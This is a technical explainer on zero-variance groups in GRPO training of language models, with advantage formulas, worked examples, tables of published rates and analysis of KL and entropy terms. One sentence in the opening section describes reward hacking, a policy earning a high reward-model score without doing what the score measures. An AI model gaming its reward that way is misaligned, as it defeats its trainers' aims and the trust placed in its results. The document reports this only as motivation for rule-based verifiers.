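# Zero-variance groups in group-relative reinforcement learning and what models learn from them

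## How does GRPO learn from a group of answers, and when does it learn nothing?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to make a 7-billion-parameter model better at mathematics, and it has since become a standard way of training models to reason. For each question, the method samples a group of answers from the model, scores them, and makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. When every answer in a group earns the same score, the group has zero variance, and there is no difference in scores to learn from. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) reports that about 40% of all groups in one training run were zero-variance groups.

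### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software running it draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. So for any prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution over answers $y$, usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. A rollout is one complete answer drawn from the policy or, for an agent that acts over many turns, one complete trajectory of actions.

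In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier scores the rollouts. The verifier is often a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on submitted code. It typically returns 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one. The original GRPO experiments instead used a learned reward model, a neural network trained to predict how good an answer is. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, because a policy can learn to earn a high score from a reward model without doing what the score was meant to measure, a problem called reward hacking.

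Training should raise the expected reward. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, called the rollout's score, is the direction that makes rollout $y$ more likely. The trainer samples some rollouts, multiplies each one's score by its reward, and averages the results. This estimator, REINFORCE, is correct on average but noisy when the sample is small. Suppose a wrong answer earned 100 points and a right one 101. Every sampled rollout would then get a strong push upwards, and the random choice of rollouts would obscure the one-point difference between right and wrong answers.

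The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, roughly the expected reward on this prompt, from the reward $R$. This does not bias the gradient estimate as long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy is the gradient of a constant, which is zero, and multiplying it by $b$ still gives zero. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a good baseline reduces the variance of the estimate. The difference $R - b$ is the simplest form of the advantage, which determines how strongly and in which direction training changes a rollout's probability.

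### From a value model to a group mean

Before GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a separate network that predicts the future reward of a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models loaded at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the value model and the reward model.

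Shao and colleagues dropped the value model for two reasons. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make accurate predictions at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Instead, they sampled several rollouts for the same question, 64 in their own run, and used the average reward as the baseline. That average estimates the reward the policy can expect on the question, and it requires more sampling but no extra network. Their model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

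For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the GRPO advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \mu)^2}$$

This advantage is a z-score, the number of standard deviations a reward lies above or below its group's mean. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any clumsy step in a correct answer. Dividing by $\sigma$ is called standard-deviation normalisation. Dr. GRPO, a well-known variant, skips this division and only subtracts the mean.

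The trainer then maximises an objective $J$, the expected average of one term $J_i$ for each rollout in the group, where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\Big]$$

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

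Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that produced the group. Clipping removes any gain from pushing this ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ or below $1-\varepsilon$, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, pulls the policy towards a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, even when every advantage is zero. Many current setups omit this penalty. *DAPO* drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and the *GRPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used implementation lists $\beta = 0$ as the default.

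### A worked example with eight rollouts

If $G = 8$ and two rollouts on a mathematics problem are correct and six are wrong, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages total +3.46 for the two correct rollouts and −3.46 for the six wrong ones, so they sum to zero, as they always do when the group mean is subtracted from each reward.

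For right-or-wrong rewards there is a closed form, which *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives. If $\hat p$ is the fraction of the group that is correct, a correct rollout has advantage $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$. For a group of eight this gives:

| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
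| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0/0, set to 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0/0, set to 0 | none present |

A lone success among seven failures gets the largest positive advantage in the table. It does not follow that such a group produces the largest update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the whole group contributes before clipping and the KL penalty come in. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average score of the correct rollouts and $\bar s_-$ that of the wrong ones. In the example with two correct answers, the group's gradient is

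$$\tfrac{1}{8}\big(2 \times 1.73\,\bar s_+ \;-\; 6 \times 0.58\,\bar s_-\big) \approx 0.433\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

and 0.433 is the standard deviation again. This holds for every mixed group, meaning a group with both correct and wrong rollouts: the update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies it. The multiplier is largest at an even split and shrinks as the group approaches agreement.

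When a group's answers are all wrong (reward 0) or all correct (reward 1), every reward equals the group mean. Every numerator and the standard deviation are then 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this undefined division by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, such as 0.000001 in verl, an open-source training library. The numerator is still 0, so every rollout gets an advantage of zero and the reward part of the objective contributes no gradient.

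For mixed groups, software can give slightly different values from those in the table. The code in verl computes the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, so +1.73 and −0.58 become about +1.62 and −0.54. *SPPO* (2026) notes that the two versions converge as groups grow. Both give advantages of exactly zero for a zero-variance group.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures because it uses rewards only relative to each other, and all eight rewards are the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that in its own training, the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, regardless of how many rollouts were wrong. Penalizing wrong answers more heavily does not change this. *DAPO* gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but the mean of an all-wrong group is then also −1, so subtracting it cancels the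 penalty.

### Other baselines built from the group

Dr. GRPO drops the division by $\sigma$, which avoids the undefined 0/0 when all rewards in a group are equal. The model still learns nothing from those rewards, because $r_i - \mu$ is zero for every rollout.

Nor does it help to choose a more careful baseline from the same rewards. The group mean has a small statistical blemish: it includes the reward of the very rollout it is meant to judge, so it is not independent of that rollout. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout only with the others:

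$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

*Long-MDR* (2026) describes two advantages of this method, which it uses to train research agents. The baseline is independent of the rollout, so it can reduce variance without changing the expected gradient, and the method needs no value model. In the example, a correct rollout now gets $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.857$ and a wrong one gets $0 - 2/7 \approx -0.286$. These are the mean-centred values, 0.75 and −0.25, multiplied by 8/7. Bay and Yearick prove that leave-one-out values always equal the mean-centred values multiplied by the constant $G/(G-1)$. A change of learning rate absorbs this factor, and a value that is zero under one method is also zero under the other.

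The same argument applies to any baseline that is a weighted average of the group's rewards. If all the rewards equal $c$, so does the baseline, and every advantage is $c - c = 0$. One example is a baseline in verl that weights each reward by the length of its rollout.

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, GRPO gives them all zero advantage because it compares them only with each other. Suppose the trainer instead uses the average reward over training so far as the baseline, one of the options that Ahmadian and colleagues describe, and that average is 0.4. Eight wrong rollouts then have an advantage of −0.4 each, and training makes all eight less likely. PPO's value model would also usually produce a non-zero advantage, since its prediction rarely matches the reward exactly.

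### A property of the sample, not of the prompt

Zero variance is a property of one group, sampled from one version of the policy, so the term "zero-variance prompts" can mislead. A prompt has a success rate $p$, the probability that a single rollout from the current policy solves it. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this probability from the number of correct rollouts in a group, which is the only one of the two available to the trainer.

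Eight failures are weak evidence that the policy cannot solve a problem. If the policy solves a prompt one time in ten, the chance that eight independent rollouts all fail is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The chance of exactly one success is about 38%, and of two or more about 19%. So if a group comes back all wrong, sampling the same prompt again without changing the model produces a mixed group more often than not. Even at a success rate of one in twenty, about a third of groups contain at least one correct answer.

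The success rate also changes as training on other prompts changes the policy, so a problem that gave only failures early on may later give mixed groups, then all-correct ones. Only a prompt with $p$ exactly 0 or 1 would yield a zero-variance group on every draw.

The same arithmetic underlies pass@k, a common measure of model ability that gives the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. For a single prompt and independent rollouts, this is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$, pass@1 is 10% and pass@8 is 57%. Policies with the same average pass@1 over a set of problems can differ widely at higher $k$. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, as does one that solves every problem half the time. At pass@8, the first policy stays at 50% while the second reaches 99.6%. The first would also produce only zero-variance groups,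 and the second almost none. Shao and colleagues found that their training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many rollouts but not pass@k, and they took this as a sign that GRPO had made correct answers more frequent without extending what the model could do.

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. At a given position in the text, it is $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$, where $v$ ranges over the possible next tokens. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). It falls to 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%, and to zero if one is certain. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with plain PPO or GRPO, entropy dropped quickly and the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical. Nearly identical rollouts tend to earn identical rewards, so low entropy makes zero-variance groups more likely.

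Answers that get the same reward can still differ, because there are many ways to be wrong. Hugging Face therefore overstates the link when it describes its log of groups with zero reward deviation as implying "little diversity for that prompt". Zhai and Wang had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt 100 simulated household tasks, with eight rollouts each, and measured how much the rollouts in each group differed in their first ten actions. Of the 25 groups in which every rollout failed, only 10 fell below their threshold for near-identical openings. In the other 15, the model had tried noticeably different things.

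## How often do zero-variance groups occur, and what sets the rate?

Published rates of zero-variance groups in training runs range from about a third of a batch to nearly all of it. They vary mostly with how well the problems' difficulty suits the model, and partly with the number of rollouts per group.

### The rate for a single prompt

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the trainer draws $G$ rollouts independently, all of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both cannot happen at once, so the probability $D$ of a zero-variance group is the sum:

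$$D(p, G) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% |

At $p = 0.05$ nearly all zero-variance groups are all-wrong, and at $p = 0.9$ nearly all are all-correct. Doubling the group size squares the probability of an all-wrong group and the probability of an all-correct group. This helps a lot on a problem the policy solves one time in twenty, but it has no effect on a problem the policy never solves.

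*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold for $p$ below which most groups have zero variance. Setting $(1-p)^G$ to one half gives $p = 1 - 2^{-1/G}$, which is 8.3% for groups of eight and 4.2% for groups of sixteen. The same paper reports that 85% of groups have zero variance at the worst point of training.

The formula assumes independent rollouts, and rollouts drawn separately from a fixed policy are independent even if they often begin with the same words. If the policy nearly always writes the same answer to a prompt, $p$ is close to 0 or 1, but the rollouts are still independent. The paper treats the dependence as negligible rather than zero, because it found that answers to a set of coding problems diverged within 10 to 20 tokens, out of about 400.

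### Why the average success rate is a poor guide

A training set contains many prompts with different success rates, and putting their average into the formula gives too low a rate. The reason is the shape of $D$. Its second derivative in $p$ is $G(G-1)\,[p^{G-2} + (1-p)^{G-2}]$, which is never negative, so the curve is convex: high at both ends and low in the middle. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

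$$\mathbb{E}\,[D(p, G)] \;\ge\; D(\mathbb{E}[p],\, G)$$

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to GRPO. The three prompts in the table above show how large the gap can be. Their average success rate is 48%. A single prompt with that rate would give zero-variance groups of eight less than 1% of the time, but the three prompts together give them 37% of the time. For groups of two, the gap is exactly twice the variance of the success rates.

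Zero-variance groups are also more common in real problem sets than the average success rate alone would suggest. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) sampled eight rollouts on each of 5,000 mathematics problems before any training. Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got an average of 1.88 of the eight right, or 23.5%. If every problem had that success rate, about 12% of the groups would have had zero variance, but 38.6% did.

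Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model's accuracy before training was about 25%, and with that success rate on every problem 32% of groups would have had zero variance. The log has 69.25%. All-correct groups alone made up 14.5%, where uniform difficulty would give 0.4%, so the model must have found some of the problems easy from early on. This is a single run with one random seed. (The paper labels its method DrGRPO, but the implementation divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.)

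Estimating success rates from a handful of rollouts also inflates the calculated zero-variance rate. The estimates scatter around the true success rates, and by Jensen's inequality this extra scatter raises the formula's average result. Nie and colleagues report a zero-variance rate of 0.90 for groups of two, compared with 0.56 when it is calculated from the average success rate. They put 57.5% of prompts at a success rate of 0 and 22.5% at a success rate of 1. These numbers are consistent only if nearly all the other prompts were close to 50%, as they would be if each estimate came from two rollouts. In that case, 80% of groups actually agreed. This is still well above 0.56, so the argument about mixed difficulty stands, but 0.90 is probably too high.

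### How much a mixed group contributes

The rate counts only groups in which every reward is equal. Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they push the policy: as in the earlier example with two correct rollouts out of eight, the standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ between correct and wrong answers. The proof by Bay and Yearick is short. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, then $\sigma^2 = k(G-k)/G^2$. Each correct reward lies $1 - k/G$ above the mean, so the advantages of the correct rollouts add up to $k(1 - k/G)/\sigma$, which equals $G\sigma$. Those of the wrong rollouts add up to $-G\sigma$, because the whole group sums to zero. Averaging over the $G$ rollouts gives the group's gradient:

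$$g = \frac{G\sigma\,\bar s_+ - G\sigma\,\bar s_-}{G} = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

This covers only right-or-wrong rewards on the first update after sampling, and it leaves out the division by answer length.

Without the division by $\sigma$, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$. That is Dr. GRPO's update. DAPO keeps GRPO's multiplier and replaces the groups for which it is zero. For groups of eight:

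| Method | Treatment of $\sigma$ | Multiplier of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | divides by it | $\sigma$ | 0.331 | 0.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | does not divide | $\sigma^2$ | 0.109 | 0.25 |
| DAPO | divides by it, and replaces groups where it is 0 | $\sigma$ | 0.331 | 0.5 |

The length of the update depends on both $\sigma$ and the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ that it multiplies. Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update, which is exact only in their one-parameter example, where the contrast always equals 1. In a language model, the contrast varies in length and tends to be longest in lopsided groups, because an average over one correct rollout, for example, keeps all of that rollout's noise. If the scores of different rollouts were equally long and at right angles to each other, the longer contrast in lopsided groups would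 exactly offset their smaller $\sigma$, and GRPO would move the parameters equally far for every mixed group.

### The extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts

The choice between $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$ changes what training optimises. Let $S_+$ and $S_-$ be the expected scores of correct and wrong answers to a prompt. The gradient of the success rate is $\nabla p = p\,S_+$. Scores average to zero over the whole policy, so $p\,S_+ + (1-p)\,S_- = 0$, and combining the two equations gives

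$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(S_+ - S_-)$$

In a large group, $\sigma^2$ approaches $p(1-p)$. Dr. GRPO therefore follows the gradient of the success rate itself. GRPO follows $\nabla p$ divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Compared with Dr. GRPO, it gives each prompt the extra weight

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This weight is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. One percentage point of improvement at either extreme therefore counts 2.3 times as much as one at $p = 0.5$. The multiplier on the contrast is still largest at $p = 0.5$ under both methods. Between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.05$, it falls from 0.5 to 0.22 for GRPO and much more steeply, from 0.25 to 0.05, for Dr. GRPO.

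The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO treated this extra weight as a bias and removed it. Whether the weight does harm depends on the purpose of the training. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, for 150 steps. The average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts rose to 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's smaller steps may explain part of that gap, since $\sigma^2$ is never more than half of $\sigma$, and a higher learning rate would close some of it. The simulation also leaves out any effect of one prompt on another, which is a large part of how a language model learns.

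At ordinary group sizes, zero-variance groups cancel much of the extra weight. At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, two thirds of groups contribute nothing, and GRPO's average multiplier is 54% of its large-group value. Reaching 95% of that value takes groups of 69 rollouts at $p = 0.05$ and 11 at $p = 0.5$. Bay and Yearick estimate that in the large-group limit, 24.7% of GRPO's total update would come from problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90%, compared with 13.9% for Dr. GRPO. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% for GRPO and 14.3% for Dr. GRPO.

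The groups that do contribute overstate the success rate on hard prompts. On a prompt with $p = 0.05$, a wrong answer should have a mean-centred advantage of −0.05. But every mixed group of eight contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125, and the average advantage of a wrong answer in such a group is about −0.145. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that this effect can make training over-penalise wrong answers on hard prompts and under-penalise them on easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the distortion without removing it.

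For mean-centred advantages, including the zeros from all-wrong groups in the average removes the distortion. A wrong answer to this prompt lands in a mixed group about 30% of the time, and its average advantage there is −0.145. Its average over all groups is therefore 30% of −0.145, or −0.044, which is −0.05 times the harmless constant 7/8. The distortion matters more when a trainer discards the zero-variance groups and replaces them.

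### Measured rates

The Big-Math dataset of mathematics problems includes the share of 64 rollouts that Llama-3.1-8B got right on each of 215,608 problems. Bay and Yearick put these solve rates into the formula and got 59% zero-variance groups at $G = 4$, 44% at $G = 8$, 32% at $G = 16$, 23% at $G = 32$ and 17% at $G = 64$. They got nearly the same results for small groups when they drew groups directly from the logged rollouts, with 43% at $G = 8$ and 30% at $G = 16$.

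The figure for $G = 64$ is too high, for the same reason that affected the estimate for groups of two on GSM8K. The 64 logged rollouts are themselves a group of 64, and they were all wrong on 4.0% of the problems and all correct on 7.2%, for a total of 11.2%. Larger groups would turn some of these problems into mixed ones, although Bay and Yearick call the 11.2% irreducible at any group size. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem, for example, fails 64 times in a row 27% of the time.

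Rates from training runs are mostly higher. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) followed two runs in which zero-variance groups made up 30% to 99% of each batch. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, where they used more than 46 million tokens. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software functions with the right arguments, and only about 20% of their prompts produced groups with differing rewards.

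| Source | Model and problems | $G$ | Zero-variance groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B on Big-Math, no training | 8 | 44% |
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K | 4 | 69% |
| *EP-GRPO* | a GRPO run on MATH | 8 | 59% |
| Yoo and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B-Base on DeepScaleR | 8 | 66% |
| Yoo and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DeepScaleR | 8 | 56% |
| Yoo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR | 8 | 51% |
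| Le and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH | 8 | 30% to 99% across this run and the next |
| Le and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k | 16 | see the row above |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on tool calls | 8 | about 80% |

The same model can give very different rates. When Le and colleagues began training Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k, only about 2% of the problems in a batch had mixed groups. Yoo and colleagues used the same base model on DeepScaleR, another mathematics set, and found mixed groups on 61% of problems with half as many rollouts. DAPO-Math-17k may well be harder than DeepScaleR, but a gap this wide suggests that something else also differed, perhaps the prompt's wording or how strictly the verifier judged answer format.

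Tool calling had a high rate of zero-variance groups even though Liu and colleagues had screened their data. They cut 63,000 single-turn examples to 2,300 by dropping those on which two rollouts from another trained model were both right or both wrong. Two rollouts are a crude test of difficulty, and they came from a different model than the one being trained. For multi-turn tasks, they removed the prompts that a stronger model failed every time, which left the easy ones in. The task itself probably also raises the rate, because the tokens of a tool call had much lower entropy than the reasoning before it, and a policy that keeps making the same call keeps getting the same reward. The pattern also appeared in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

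### From all-wrong to all-correct

As the success rate on a prompt climbs from 0 to 1, the chance of an all-wrong group falls and the chance of an all-correct group rises. Their sum falls until $p = 0.5$ and then goes back up. Over a whole training set, the total can move in either direction while its composition changes steadily. Yoo and colleagues give both shares for three models, before training and averaged over the first 200 steps:

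| Model | All-wrong before | All-correct before | All-wrong in training | All-correct in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 74.2% | 0.02% | 61.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 63.3% | 0.02% | 47.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.5% | 0.00% | 30.1% | 21.1% |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the total barely changed, from 49.5% to 51.2%, because the all-wrong share fell by two fifths while a fifth of the groups became all-correct. Tracking only the total would have missed this shift.

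The share of zero-variance groups moved in opposite directions in the two runs by Le and colleagues. On MATH, it rose during training as the small model produced more all-correct groups. On the harder DAPO-Math-17k, almost every group was all-wrong at first, and the share fell as the model began to solve some of the problems.

*EP-GRPO* reports that the share of zero-variance groups on MATH rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, and takes this as a sign that the model does not outgrow the problem. If the additional groups were all-correct, as on MATH in the run by Le and colleagues, the increase would show that the model had mastered more of its training set. The total share doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it combines all-correct and all-wrong groups.

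With enough training on a fixed set of solvable problems, almost all groups should become all-correct. This happened in Bay and Yearick's simulation, where the formula closely matched the measured rate ($R^2 = 0.999$). Because the simulated rollouts were independent by design, the match is more a check of their algebra than a test of a theory of language models. They also fitted the formula to the share of all-correct prompts that *DAPO* logged in a real run. It fitted well ($R^2 = 0.92$), but a generic curve that rises and levels off fitted better (0.98).

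Once a prompt is all-correct, it tends to stay that way. For most of training in Liu and colleagues' work, over 80% of the prompts that were all-correct in one pass through the data were all-correct in the next for single-turn tasks, and over 90% for multi-turn tasks. Predicting further ahead is harder. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) finds that some prompts give zero-variance groups throughout training, but that a prompt's current success rate only weakly predicts which ones will.

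The two shares also call for opposite responses, because a high all-wrong share means the problems are too hard for the model and a high all-correct share means they are too easy. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends logging the two separately, starting at the first step, next to the mean and standard deviation of the reward.

In Verma's example, a 32-billion-parameter model was training on competition mathematics with eight rollouts per prompt. On about 70% of steps, the reward and the loss were both exactly zero because the batch contained only all-wrong groups. The run appeared to have failed, and Verma had drafted the order to stop it before checking the remaining steps. Those steps had an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning from them.

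*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) plots only the share of groups that are all wrong, which started at roughly 90% in its sparse-reward experiment and fell during training. It leaves out all-correct groups because the experiment was about failure to find any reward, and late in training all-correct groups result from success.

A rise in the combined share can still be an early sign of collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) trained reasoning models to give shorter answers. In its stable runs, the share of groups with zero reward variance stayed below 35%. In the runs that later collapsed, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. The 50% threshold does not carry over to other setups. The 4-billion-parameter model of Yoo and colleagues averaged 51% over its first 200 steps, while its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.4% to 27.8%.

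## Does a zero-variance group really leave the model unchanged?

A zero-variance group adds nothing to the reward part of GRPO's gradient. It can still change the model through the rest of the loss, because a KL penalty or an entropy bonus acts on every rollout regardless of reward. This side effect stabilised training in one small experiment, but it seems to have done harm in experiments on agents and on hard mathematics problems.

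### The reward term is zero on every pass

Trainers often make several passes over the same batch of rollouts. After the first gradient step, the policy is no longer the one that sampled the batch, so the probability ratio $\rho$ in the objective moves away from 1. This makes no difference to a zero-variance group. *ExTra* (2026) proves this by noting that if $A_i = 0$, then $\rho A_i$ and its clipped version are both zero for any value of $\rho$. The reward term is therefore constant in the parameters and has zero gradient.

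*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that without a KL penalty, the size of the gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's formula for mixed groups.

Some recipes have no other term in the loss. *LEEPS* (2026), a method for choosing training prompts, sets $\beta = 0$ and also keeps the KL penalty out of the reward. If a trainer subtracts a KL penalty from each rollout's reward, two equally wrong answers usually get slightly different rewards, so the group no longer has zero variance.

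### A KL penalty pulls towards the reference model

When the KL penalty is part of the loss, it stays active in all-correct and all-wrong groups, as *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, points out. For a prompt $x$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

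Training moves against this gradient, so answers that are more likely than under the reference model lose probability and the others gain it. If the policy still equals the reference model, the logarithm is zero for every answer, so the gradient is zero.

Suppose the reference model solved a problem half the time and the policy now solves it 99% of the time. In 92% of groups, all eight rollouts will then be correct. The reward term contributes no gradient in those groups, so the KL penalty pulls the success rate back towards 50%. This pull is weak. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer, the KL gradient is about 0.045, which a weight of $\beta = 0.04$ reduces to 0.002, compared with a reward gradient of 0.5 for an evenly split group. The pull is also self-limiting, because mixed groups become more common as the success rate falls, and their reward term pushes the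 rate back up.

Weak pulls, such as the KL penalty's, can matter if most groups in the batch have zero variance, or if mixed groups disappear for a long time. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Mixed groups normally determine that average. Without them it shrinks, and a small KL gradient can eventually produce steps of ordinary size.

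### An entropy bonus has no safe resting point

Some trainers add an entropy bonus, $\lambda H(\pi_\theta)$, to the objective to stop the policy from settling on one answer too early. The bonus's gradient at each token position is $-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model, which at least writes coherent text. An entropy bonus pushes it toward making every token in the vocabulary equally likely, which would produce gibberish. In a mixed group, the reward term opposes the bonus wherever unlikely tokens lead to wrong answers, but in a zero-variance group the reward term has no gradient to oppose it.

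### The divisor changes the size of the step

Deleting zero-variance groups can change the update even when the loss has no KL penalty or entropy bonus, because the trainer averages the loss over the batch. Suppose 8 of 32 groups have mixed rewards and all rollouts are equally long. If the trainer deletes the other 24 groups and averages over the remaining 8, the gradient becomes four times as large. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), a paper on training models to use software tools, proves that removing zero-advantage rollouts leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the trainer keeps the original divisor.

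Adam divides the gradient by its own recent size, which cancels any constant factor. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, reports that Adam absorbed most of the change in practice. Yu trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on simulated airline customer service for 20 steps, with two random seeds. The mean reward on held-out tasks was 0.5625 and 0.55 when the zero-variance groups stayed in, and 0.4125 and 0.5375 when the trainer dropped them. The difference was 0.15 for the first seed but only 0.0125 for the second, and two short runs cannot rule out a moderate effect. The cancellation is also imperfect because the number of mixed groups varies from step to step, so dropping the zero-variance groups gives extra weight to steps with few mixed groups.

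### Other prompts move the same parameters

Even if a prompt contributes no gradient, the model's answers to it can change. All prompts share one set of parameters. If a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ follows the gradient $g_B$ from prompt $B$, the log-probability of an answer $y$ to prompt $A$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_A) \approx \eta\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_A) \cdot g_B$$

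This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. Past batches also affect the model, because Adam steps along a running average of earlier gradients, so the parameters keep moving for a while after the last mixed group. In the run that Verma nearly stopped, the model was probably still changing on many of the steps with zero loss.

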